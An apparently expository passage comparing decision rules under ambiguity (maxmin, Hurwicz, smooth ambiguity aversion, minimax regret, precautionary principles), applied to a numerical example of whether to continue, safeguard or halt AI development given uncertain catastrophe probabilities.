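Suppose a person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No probabilities can explain these preferences, because someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. By the same reasoning, she must think black also has less than a 50% chance there, yet the two chances have to add up to 100%.

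Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, also describe Ellsberg's version with a single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

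Risk aversion can't be the reason. A risk-averse person would take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100, but every bet on the urns pays either $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning matters. In the running example, risk aversion would make the loss of 150 count for more, while ambiguity aversion changes how the decision-maker treats the range of p. The distinction matters because a case for precaution need not depend on ambiguity aversion. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Stewart (2025) cites in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, bases precaution on giving more weight to worse outcomes, which a person could do even if she knew p exactly.

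Experimenters have found ambiguity aversion in business owners, trade union leaders, executives and actuaries as well as students. People dislike ambiguity about an unlikely loss, probably because they fear that the true chance is higher. This dislike fades as the loss becomes more likely, and in one study people preferred ambiguity when the probability was about one half, where they could hope that the true chance was lower. If the same holds for AI, someone who puts p at about 2% may find the poor evidence alarming, while someone who puts it at 70% may find it reassuring.

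The aversion also shrinks considerably when people put a price on each bet separately instead of comparing them. These experiments show how people choose, so they can't settle whether a government should choose the same way.

### Maxmin, Hurwicz and smooth ambiguity aversion

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. They suggest that a person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a whole set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility:

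V(option) = minimum, over every p in the set, of the option's expected utility at p

She then chooses the option with the highest V. In the single urn, the lowest expected winnings are $33 for red, $0 for black, $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow", so the rule reproduces the usual choices.

In the running example, every outcome is a loss, so the rule favours the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. When p ranges from 0.1% to 50%, the worst expected losses are 75 for Continue, 40.5 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt, so she should choose Halt.

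All three worst cases are at the upper end of the range, because a higher p never makes an option better. The lower end could be 0.1% or 30% without affecting the choice. She should choose Continue if the upper end is below 4%, Safeguards if it is between 4% and 36%, and Halt if it is higher. If she uses the middle half of the AI researchers' answers in the 2024 survey (1% to 25%), she should choose Safeguards. If she uses the middle half of the safety leaders' answers (14% to 50%), she should choose Halt. Because no number of low estimates can offset a high one, anyone who wants a halt has a strong incentive to get one high estimate accepted as credible.

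A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz is less one-sided. It gives a weight *a* to an option's worst case and the remaining weight to its best:

Score = a × worst expected loss + (1 − a) × best expected loss

The score is 0.15 + 74.85*a* for Continue, 3.075 + 37.425*a* for Safeguards, and 30 for Halt. Continue has the lowest score when *a* is below about 0.08, Safeguards when *a* is between about 0.08 and 0.72, and Halt when *a* is above that. Someone who weights the best and worst cases equally (*a* = 0.5) should therefore choose Safeguards, and only a fairly pessimistic person should choose Halt.

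However, the expected losses in the example rise linearly with p, so giving the worst case a weight of *a* amounts to setting p at 0.1% + 49.9% × *a*. A weight of one half gives 25.05%, the arithmetic mean of the lowest and highest estimates. People who can't agree on p may find it no easier to agree on *a*, although *a* expresses an attitude to ambiguity, which a government could choose openly.

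The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, also uses the estimates between the extremes. The decision-maker gives a weight to each value of p and works out an option's expected loss at each. She then averages these losses in a way that makes the large ones count for more than their share. With two values of p and an exponential form, the calculation is:

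Adjusted loss = (1/k) × ln(w₁ × e^(k × L₁) + w₂ × e^(k × L₂))

Here L₁ and L₂ are the option's expected losses at the two values of p, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and k measures aversion to ambiguity. Suppose she gives equal weight to 0.1% and 50%. As k approaches zero, the adjusted loss of Safeguards approaches 21.8, the ordinary average of 3.075 and 40.5. It rises to 25.2 when k is 0.02, passes Halt's loss of 30 when k is about 0.054, and reaches 33.8 when k is 0.1. Continue's adjusted loss starts at 37.6, already above Halt's, and rises with k, so Continue is never the best option.

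A coefficient of 0.054 seems to be a strong aversion to ambiguity. Someone with this coefficient who found two models equally credible, one putting her expected loss at 0 and the other at 40, would accept a sure loss of 29 to avoid the ambiguity, although the average is only 20. A mildly ambiguity-averse person should therefore still choose Safeguards. If she reduced the weight on the 50% estimate from one half to a quarter, she would need a coefficient of about 0.13 to choose Halt. Evidence for the low estimate can therefore change her choice, which it can't under maxmin. As k grows without limit, the smooth model converges to maxmin.

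| Rule | What the choice depends on | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Upper end of the range for p | Below 4% | 4% to 36% | Above 36% |
| Hurwicz, p from 0.1% to 50% | Weight on the worst case | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.72 | Above 0.72 |
| Smooth, equal weight on 0.1% and 50% | Aversion to ambiguity, k | Never | Below 0.054 | Above 0.054 |

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

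The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg's choices soon after they appeared. If a person betting on the single urn prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", he argued, she should also prefer a coin toss between her two favourite bets to a coin toss between the two she rejected. But both coin tosses give her a 50% chance of $100, whatever colour comes out of the urn. An ambiguity-averse person can reply that the coin removes the ambiguity she disliked, so her preferences between single bets needn't carry over to the coin tosses.

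Objections about choices over time are harder to answer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that people who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information. The safety test that widened the range for p shows how this could happen with AI.

Suppose a maxmin decision-maker puts p at exactly 15%. She should then choose Safeguards, which has an expected loss of 14.25, but she can first run the test for free. As before, a safe system has an 80% chance of passing, and a dangerous one has either a 10% or a 98% chance of passing.

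1. If the system passes, p is between about 2% and 18%, and she should keep Safeguards.
2. If it fails, p is between about 2% and 44%. The worst expected loss of Safeguards is now 36, so she should switch to Halt.
3. Before the test, her worst expected loss from reacting in this way is 18.7. This is the figure if dangerous systems nearly always pass, because she would then mostly be halting over safe systems that failed.

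If the maxmin decision-maker foresees her own reaction, she should refuse the test, and even pay up to about 4.4 to avoid it. Someone with a single probability for each possibility never has a reason to pay to avoid information in a case like this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a maxmin decision-maker who doesn't foresee her reaction can pay a small amount for a plan, abandon it when news arrives, and end up worse off in every possible case than if she had never paid.

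One defence is that she can commit in advance to keeping Safeguards whatever the test shows, just as a smoker who wants to quit throws away her cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker has a physical craving she can't reason away, whereas people can change how they handle uncertainty if they don't like the consequences. Governments do have a reason to commit themselves, since their successors may think differently, but a test is worthless if they have committed to ignoring its result.

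Another defence, from Eran Hanany and Klibanoff, changes how she updates. After the test, she discards whichever probabilities would make her abandon her original plan. This keeps her consistent, but her beliefs then depend on her plan as well as on the evidence. In one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, a person can pay to improve her result if a yellow ball comes up. She then learns that the ball isn't yellow. She bets on red if she paid and on black if she didn't, even though the payment no longer affects which bet is better.

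The defenders' best point is probably that a belief needs more than consistency. A person who picks 3% arbitrarily and updates it perfectly will never refuse free information, but she had no good reason to start there. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves credit the founders of ambiguity theory with highlighting that standard Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Both approaches are therefore imperfect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections to ambiguity aversion have little force for a single decision with no news to come. But AI developers test systems constantly, and a rule that can penalise learning from those tests has a serious disadvantage.

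Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit learned in everyday life, where a stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it. People learn to avoid such bets and continue to do so in experiments where nobody can rig anything. An experiment by Yoram Halevy also suggests that a mistake is involved, because people who correctly combined the stages of a lottery with known odds were typically not averse to ambiguity.

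AI resembles the rigged bet in one respect, since companies that profit from releasing a system also produce much of the evidence that it is safe. A regulator has good reason to discount that evidence, but she can do so by raising her estimate of p, without adopting a rule that considers only the worst case.

### When the precautions are ambiguous too

Halt has looked like the cautious choice because only p has been ambiguous so far, and Halt's loss is 30 whatever p is. If that loss is also uncertain, a worst-case rule can favour a different option. Suppose the loss from a halt could be as high as 60, because AI might have cured diseases that will otherwise keep killing people. Under maxmin, Halt's worst expected loss is then 60, and Safeguards becomes the best option, with a worst expected loss of 40.5.

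Worst-case reasoning switches from Halt to Safeguards once the benefits lost by halting could exceed 40.5, or 44 if a catastrophe would also forfeit them. In one version of his model, Jones assumed that AI would halve mortality, which put those benefits at about 44. A decision-maker who can't rule out somewhat larger benefits should, by worst-case reasoning, choose Safeguards over Halt.

Rivals who continue development can change the maxmin choice even more. Suppose a share r of the total risk comes from developers abroad whom the country making the decision can't influence. Halt leaves that share in place, and Safeguards halves only the domestic share. At a p of 50%, the expected losses are 75 for Continue, 40.5 + 37.5r for Safeguards and 30 + 75r for Halt. The table shows the maxmin choice for three views of how large the foreign share could be.

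| Largest credible foreign share of the risk | Continue | Safeguards | Halt | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 40.5 | 30 | Halt |
| Half | 75 | 59.25 | 67.5 | Safeguards |
| All | 75 | 78 | 105 | Continue |

The choice changes from Halt to Safeguards at a share of 28% and from Safeguards to Continue at 92%. If it is credible that the country's actions will make no difference, the worst case is that it pays for precautions and the catastrophe happens anyway, so maxmin favours doing nothing. A very pessimistic government could therefore choose the same policy as one that thinks AI is safe.

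This result assumes the foreign share is fixed. The share would fall if a halt persuaded other countries to join, and rise if it pushed researchers to move abroad. Worst-case reasoning doesn't help her judge which is more likely, since it depends only on which outcomes are credible.

### Worst-case rules in regulation

Lawyers usually discuss a simpler rule called maximin, which compares the worst *outcomes* of the options and ignores probabilities. In the version of the running example without rivals, the worst outcome is a loss of 150 for Continue, 153 for Safeguards (the catastrophe happens despite the spending) and 30 for Halt. Maximin therefore favours Halt for any p above zero. It also ranks Safeguards below Continue, because halving the risk doesn't remove the worst outcome and the spending adds to the loss.

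The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when regulators may use maximin. Knightian uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Sunstein calls it bounded if they can at least put a probability between two limits. If the range is narrow enough, regulators don't need a special rule. For example, they should adopt a regulation that costs $100 million if its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Safeguards passes the same kind of test when p is between 5% and 30%.

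For wider ranges, economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes maximin ignores probabilities, but under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none to ignore. He accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that the objection can succeed when the limits of the range are known and all the probabilities within it are small.

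His own test is based on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited people who care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Suppose one option leads to either 10 or −5 and another to either 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but that choice is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for example if it is a matter of life and death.

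A halt does badly on the second part because it gives up 30. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that a society facing many uncertain hazards could spend everything on removing the first few and have nothing left for harms that are 90% likely. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. In the running example, his test seems to favour a measure like Safeguards, which gives up only 3, even though strict maximin ranks it last.

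Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, applies maximin to AI more directly. He is answering Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Regulators already act on risks they can't measure precisely, he says, such as pandemics and climate change. If regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he thinks it is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. He offers California's proposed safety bill SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. (The governor vetoed it later that month.)

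Tokson also argues that the risk estimates have some basis. People can judge the chance that AI will surpass humans by looking at the tasks where it already has. They can judge the chance of misalignment by looking at existing systems that have misbehaved, and the danger to humanity by looking at the species that humans have driven extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that someone still has to judge how closely these precedents resemble AI.

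Tokson says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, but in the 2023 AI Impacts survey only about half did. At p = 10%, Safeguards already has the lowest expected loss, so anyone who accepts that figure can justify regulation without maximin. Maximin makes a difference mainly when p is very low or when the proposal is as drastic as a halt, and Tokson's article defends neither a halt nor action on tiny risks.

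Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects maximin and wants US agencies to use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks. He proposes three changes:

- An amendment to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, that would tell agencies how to evaluate policies affecting such risks.
- A set of non-binding principles that would encourage agencies to look for these risks and not to dismiss one merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.
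- An executive order that would require relevant agencies to report every year on the risks in their field, with expert estimates and proposals for reducing them.

One of his examples against maximin is a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden danger. Maximin would require regulators to reject it. He also points out that catastrophic risks often exist on both sides, since AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, and that most policies reduce a danger without removing it. A rule to avoid the worst outcome doesn't help a regulator choose between ten ways to prepare for a pandemic, because the worst outcome remains possible under all ten.

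Phillips-Robins's claim that deep uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking is less convincing. He argues, following the economist Milton Friedman, that people who refuse to state probabilities still act as if they had them, for instance when they decide whether to cross a road. Ellsberg's urn problems are a counterexample, because no probabilities fit the choices most people make in them. Phillips-Robins could reply that these people are making a mistake, but Friedman's argument was about how people actually choose, not how they should.

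However, if an agency's calculation depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins would also require a persuasive case in words. That seems a sensible check, but he doesn't say how persuasive the case must be, and officials who distrust a policy could use the requirement to block it.

### The precautionary principle and its limits

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions even when scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof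 on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner interprets the precautionary principle as a limited form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He would apply it only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, risk an unacceptable outcome otherwise, and have reason to think that outcome is realistic. AI arguably meets all the conditions other than the one about gains. Whether it meets that one depends on the policy, and a halt to AI development probably fails it for anyone who expects AI to extend lives.

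In a 2025 reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the principle's verdict depends on how many decisions one considers at once, a problem that also affects cut-offs for small probabilities. Suppose companies plan 100 AI releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the principle applies only to risks above 1%. No single release triggers the principle, but all 100 together do, because their combined risk is 9.5%. The principle includes no rule for whether to assess the releases separately or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one decision at a time, as they often have with climate change, and so doubts that the principle would lead them to ban powerful AI.

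Expected value largely avoids this problem. Each release adds 0.15 to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if it also brings benefits worth 0.3. All 100 together add about 14 and bring benefits worth 30, so they are worthwhile as a group too. The method can still go wrong if the releases make one another more dangerous. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, in which many banks gradually weaken the system until one shock brings it down. She suggests monitoring the resilience of the whole system, much as central banks do with stress tests.

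Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two versions of the principle conflict with other plausible requirements. Both versions let people trade a small increase in the risk of catastrophe for large enough ordinary benefits. He observes that most people already accept such trades for AI, since they support potentially dangerous research because it could reduce traffic deaths or improve medical diagnoses. His proofs need only judgements about which outcomes are more likely, not numerical probabilities.

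The first version forbids any option that makes a catastrophe sufficiently more likely than an alternative does. Suppose "sufficiently" means by at least one percentage point. Policies A, B and C carry risks of 2%, 2.6% and 3.2%, and each offers far greater benefits than the one before. B is at least as good as A because the extra risk is small enough to accept for the added benefits, and C is at least as good as B for the same reason. But C is 1.2 percentage points riskier than A, so the principle requires choosing A over C. These preferences are circular, and a regulator who followed them could replace A with B and B with C, only to have to return to A.

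The second version favors options whose risk is below a fixed threshold over options above it. This avoids the circle, but it can allow each part of a decision while ruling out the whole. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a regulator considers AI for medicine and AI for transport, each with a 0.6% risk of catastrophe. She can approve either one, but the two together exceed the threshold, even if neither affects the other. Vredenburgh's problem with scope has the same structure. To avoid this conflict, the regulator would have to consider together every product that anyone will ever propose, which Stefánsson points out is not feasible. She could instead set a limit on total risk and divide it among industries in advance, but that would require the numerical estimates that the principle was supposed to do without.

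Defenders of the principle can refuse every trade between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. That is consistent, but Stefánsson considers it too implausible to take seriously, and it would forbid most of the AI research that people now accept. Defenders can instead apply the principle only under complete ignorance, when nobody can say whether one option is more dangerous than another. Stefánsson's results don't cover such cases, but people who argue about AI policy are usually willing to say which option is more dangerous.

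Some defenders reply that catastrophes and ordinary benefits can't be measured on one scale, or that the uncertainty is too deep for such proofs to apply. Stewart shows that these replies don't remove the conflict. His version of the proof needs only one pair of options in which the second is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe but is still acceptable, so nobody has to rank all outcomes or compare all probabilities. Anyone who admits that such a pair exists has to give up the principle in that form.

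Defenders can also read the principle as a rule about how much evidence officials should require, or who has to supply it, rather than as a rule for choosing between options. A government could follow the Wingspread statement by requiring AI developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. The impossibility results don't apply to that requirement, but officials would still need some other way to decide how safe a system must be.

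Stewart suggests combining caution with trade-offs in two steps. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one probability in her set, then uses maxmin to choose among them. In the running example with p from 0.1% to 50%, all three options pass the first step and the second selects Halt, as maxmin alone would. The first step can't change the choice here because Halt, which has the smallest worst-case loss, is also the best option when p is 50%.

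## Minimax regret

With p between 0.1% and 50%, maxmin expected utility selects Halt because it compares each option only at the value of p where that option does worst. If p is really 0.1%, Halt gives up benefits worth 30 to avoid an expected loss of 0.15, but maxmin leaves that mistake out of the comparison. Minimax regret counts both benefits given up needlessly and disasters that a better choice would have made less likely.

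An option's regret at a given p is how much more it loses than the best available option would:

Regret = the option's expected loss at p − the smallest expected loss of any option at p

The rule is to find each option's largest regret over the range and pick the option for which that figure is smallest.

| Option | Regret at 0.1% | At 4% | At 36% | At 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
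| Continue | 0 | 0 | 24 | 45 | 45 |
| Safeguards | 2.925 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Halt | 29.85 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 29.85 |

Minimax regret favours Safeguards. Whatever p is, Safeguards loses at most 10.5 more than the best choice, while Halt could lose almost 30 more and Continue 45 more.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. The economist Jürg Niehans had published the same idea in 1948. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Savage objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst cases. They find the rule appealing because the largest regret measures how far an option can be from the best choice, but they don't think decision theory shows it to be more intelligent than maximin or expected value. In their view, once a decision-maker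 has discarded options that are never better than some rival and sometimes worse, there are reasonable ways to choose among the rest but no single best way.

### Losses that no option can prevent

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a practical reason to prefer regret to worst-case loss. Suppose every option does badly in one disastrous scenario. A planner who looks only at the largest loss will choose whichever option is slightly less bad in that scenario, even if another option is far better in every other scenario. Minimax regret avoids this because the loss common to all options cancels out when regret is calculated. The planner also doesn't need to estimate that common loss, which is often the hardest part to estimate.

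This makes a large difference when foreign developers may cause some of the risk. Maxmin favoured Continue if it was credible that they caused all of it. Under minimax regret, that case has little effect on the choice, because the regret in it is only 3 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt. If the foreign share could be anything from none to all, the largest regrets are 45 for Continue, 10.5 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt, so the choice is still Safeguards.

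### Which estimates determine the choice

In the running example, minimax regret depends only on the two ends of the range, because each option's regret is largest at one of them. As p rises, an option's regret falls to zero, stays there while the option is the best one, and then rises.

If the lower end stays at 0.1%, the upper end can move a long way without changing the choice:

- Continue's regret at an upper end of u is 75u − 3, provided u is between 4% and 36%. This is smaller than Safeguards' regret of 2.925 at the lower end only if u is below about 7.9%.
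- Safeguards' regret at an upper end above 36% is 75u − 27. This exceeds Halt's regret of 29.85 only if u is above about 76%.

Maxmin switches to Halt at an upper end of 36%, whatever the lower end is. Minimax regret also depends on the lower end. With the upper end at 50%, it chooses Halt only if the lower end is above 22%, because raising the lower end reduces the largest regret Halt could bring. The middle half of the AI safety leaders' answers runs from 14% to 50%, so its lower end is below that threshold. Over this range, the largest regret is 10.5 for Safeguards and 16.5 for Halt, so minimax regret favours Safeguards, whereas maxmin favoured Halt.

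When there are only two options and p is the only unknown, minimax regret gives the same answer as setting p at the midpoint of the range, so it is just as arbitrary. The two options' regrets grow at the same rate on either side of the value of p where the better option changes, so the choice depends on which end of the range is further from that value. A hundred new forecasts of 1% would not change the choice, but a single credible forecast of 80% would change it to Halt.

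Anderson and Zachary make a similar criticism. Planners often adopt minimax regret because they can't justify probabilities for their scenarios, but the result may then depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that, under certain conditions, a planner who sets n quantities would get the same answer using only n + 1 or fewer of the scenarios. For a single quantity, such as the size of a safety budget, at most two scenarios would determine the answer, however many the planner had prepared. They suggest building extreme scenarios around a set of core ones and requiring each extreme to be less probable than its core scenario. That reduces the influence of the extremes, but it requires some of the probability judgements the planner was trying to avoid.

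### When an unchosen option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others, even if the new option ranks last. Suppose a fourth option, Rush, speeds up AI development. It brings extra benefits worth 44 and doubles the probability of catastrophe, so its expected loss is 300p − 44.

| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 50% | Largest regret | Largest regret without Rush |
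|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 43.85 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Safeguards | 46.8 | 10.5 | 46.8 | 10.5 |
| Halt | 73.7 | 0 | 73.7 | 29.85 |
| Rush | 0 | 76 | 76 | – |

Including Rush changes the choice from Safeguards to Continue, even though Rush has the largest regret. Expected value at a fixed p and maxmin avoid this problem because they score each option independently of the others.

This leaves the process open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding a suitably designed decoy. They especially worry about planners who choose among projects that firms propose. A company that wanted to avoid safety rules could similarly propose Rush without expecting anyone to accept it. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes this harder, because one extreme proposal has less effect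 on a median.

Defenders reply that the new option isn't irrelevant. The economist Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret from a set of axioms, one of which is that a new option can't change the choice among the existing ones if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. Rush doesn't meet that condition because it is the best option whenever p is below about 21%. With Rush available, the decision-maker could be missing a large benefit, and a rule about missed opportunities should respond to that.

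This explains why the ranking can change, but it doesn't make the new ranking sensible. With or without Rush, Continue is better than Safeguards by 2.925 when p is 0.1%, and worse by 34.5 when p is 50%. Adding Rush, which the decision-maker won't choose, seems a poor reason to let the 2.925 outweigh the 34.5. The problem has no complete solution within this family of rules. Anderson and Zachary also prove that any rule that depends only on regrets, responds smoothly to them and never reverses a ranking in this way amounts to minimising expected loss for some set of probabilities. A decision-maker can at least repeat the calculation with each unchosen option removed in turn, and treat the result as fragile if it changes.

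The verdict can also depend on whether she considers measures separately or together. In an example adapted from Anderson and Zachary, there are two identical safety programmes. Funding one wastes 3 if AI is safe, and not funding it loses 4 if AI is dangerous. Considered alone, each programme deserves funding, because the largest regret is 3 with funding and 4 without it. Considered together, funding both could waste 6 and funding neither could lose 8, while funding only one has a largest regret of 4, so the rule recommends funding only one. This is a reasonable hedge, but it would be awkward if two agencies each decided on one programme without consulting the other, because they would fund both.

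### Changing course without new evidence

Options also disappear over time, and this can make a decision-maker abandon her plan. Suppose p ranges from 0.1% to 74%. With all three original options available, Safeguards has a largest regret of 28.5 and Halt 29.85, so she chooses Safeguards. A treaty then rules out Continue, which she had already rejected. Halt's regret at 0.1% is now measured relative to Safeguards and falls to 26.9, which is below Safeguards' 28.5. She should therefore switch to Halt, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

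Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use a similar effect to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be easy or hard. The following numbers, which fit their conditions, show how it works:

- Studying on both days is worth 0 if the exam is easy and 7 if it is hard.
- Playing on the first day and studying on the second is worth 3 either way.
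- Playing on both days is worth 5 if the exam is easy and 2 if it is hard.

The largest regrets are 5, 4 and 5, so she plans to play first and study later. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. Of the two remaining options, studying now has a largest regret of 2 and playing again has a largest regret of 1, so she plays.

If she still counts the lost chance to study on both days, the regrets remain 4 and 5, and she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the comparison always prevents such reversals, provided no new information arrives. The decision-maker in the treaty example could likewise keep comparing her options with Continue. A person who minimises regret over only the options still open may be unable to carry out a plan. That seems a worse fault than counting lost options, though some philosophers and economists would object that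 only open options should matter.

Minimax regret is harder to keep consistent over time when new information arrives. Regret must still be measured against options that are no longer available, but this is no longer enough, and the person's beliefs must also meet demanding conditions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that remains consistent as data arrive.

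Minimax regret handles the earlier example of a free safety test better than maxmin, under which the decision-maker would have paid to avoid the test. Under minimax regret, she keeps Safeguards whether the system passes or fails, so she has no reason to avoid the test but also gains nothing from it.

### Giving some estimates less weight

With a range, each estimate counts either fully or not at all. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, instead give each probability a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. The decision-maker multiplies each option's expected regret under each probability by that probability's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. This is the same as ordinary minimax regret when all the weights are 1, and the same as maximizing expected value when the set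 contains only one probability.

Suppose she gives full weight to every estimate from 0.1% to 50% but is unsure how much to give Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, where Safeguards has a regret of 47.25. At full weight, that regret exceeds Halt's 29.85, so she should choose Halt. At half weight, it counts as 23.6, so she should keep Safeguards. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.63, so she only has to decide whether the estimate deserves more or less than that.

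Weights can also change with evidence. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the probability of the evidence under its estimate, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1 again. The earlier warning sign raised two experts' estimates from 0.1% and 50% to 0.2% and 66.7%. With equal weights, the largest regrets are now 23 for Safeguards and 29.7 for Halt, which favours Safeguards. However, the sceptic had thought the sign only two-thirds as likely as the worried expert had, so the sceptic's weight falls to 0.67. This reduces Halt's largest weighted regret to 19.8 and makes Halt the best choice. The arithmetic mean also favoured Halt once the experts' weights had changed.

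If one unchanging process generates all the evidence, such as repeated tosses of the same coin, the weights eventually concentrate on the most accurate probability and the method converges to expected value. Halpern and Leung warn that this way of updating is not appropriate otherwise. This seriously limits its use for AI, because each new system may differ from those that produced the earlier evidence.

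Their definition of regret also differs from the one in the running example. They compare each option with whatever would have been best *once the outcome is known*, and only then average over the outcomes. Suppose Safeguards would prevent exactly half of the catastrophes that Continue would cause, and p is 50%. There are three possible outcomes:

- No catastrophe was coming (50%). Continue would have been best, and the regret of Safeguards is 3.
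- Safeguards prevents the catastrophe (25%). It was the best choice, so its regret is 0.
- The catastrophe happens despite Safeguards (25%). Halt would have been best, and the regret is 153 − 30 = 123.

The average is 32.25. On this definition, the largest regrets over the range are 66.75 for Continue, 32.25 for Safeguards and 29.98 for Halt, so minimax regret narrowly favors Halt. If the decision-maker consults only the experts at 0.1% and 50%, reducing the weight on the 50% expert to 0.9 lowers the largest regret for Safeguards to 29.0 and makes it the best choice again.

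One definition of regret compares a decision with the choice of someone who knows the correct p, and the other with the choice of someone who knows whether the catastrophe will happen. The former seems better suited to a disagreement between forecasters, since even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. An official who expects the public to judge her by results may still care more about the latter.

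### Comparisons with other rules

Anderson and Zachary tested minimax regret on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the rule that minimises the worst cost. Someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result. But equally likely scenarios suit a rule that treats them alike, so the test is weak evidence about problems where one scenario is much less likely than the other.

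In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) studied the more realistic problem of when the manager of a bus fleet should replace an engine instead of continuing to maintain it. The manager has limited data on how far buses travel each month. The manager can treat the estimates from those data as correct, or plan for the worst distribution of mileage that the data don't rule out at some level of confidence, from 0 (trusting the estimates) to 1 (preparing for anything).

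They simulated plans with different levels of confidence over a grid of possible true distributions, drawing 100 samples of 55 observations for each. The best level depended on the criterion they used to score the plans:

| Criterion | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Best worst-case performance (maximin) | 0.36 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.1 |
| Best average, with all distributions equally likely | 0 |

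Minimax regret thus led to some caution, but much less than maximin. Even maximin didn't lead to a plan built around the most extreme case, because such a plan can do badly in the others. These differences may not be the same size for AI. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above their empirical estimates so that uncertainty about mileage would matter. The manager in their model also had records of past mileage, whereas nobody has records of AI catastrophes.

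Che, Li and Luo (2026) ask in *Learning Against Nature* how someone should learn from data of unknown quality. Their learner receives a series of signals about whether a claim is true. Each signal is right with the same probability, which could be anything from 50% (pure noise) to 100%. Under maxmin, she would assume the signals were noise and ignore them. Under minimax regret, she compares her belief with that of an observer who knows how reliable the signals are, so ignoring good data counts as a mistake too.

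If the learner starts at 50% and sees one favourable signal, the informed observer's belief could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. With regret measured by squared error, the learner should move to 75%, halfway between the extremes. With many signals from a fixed and informative source, she eventually learns the truth, but much more slowly than the informed observer. After n signals, her error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n), while the observer's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn), where C and D are constants. Quadrupling the data therefore only doubles the exponent for her error, but quadruples the exponent in the bound on the observer's. Che and colleagues call this the price of robustness.

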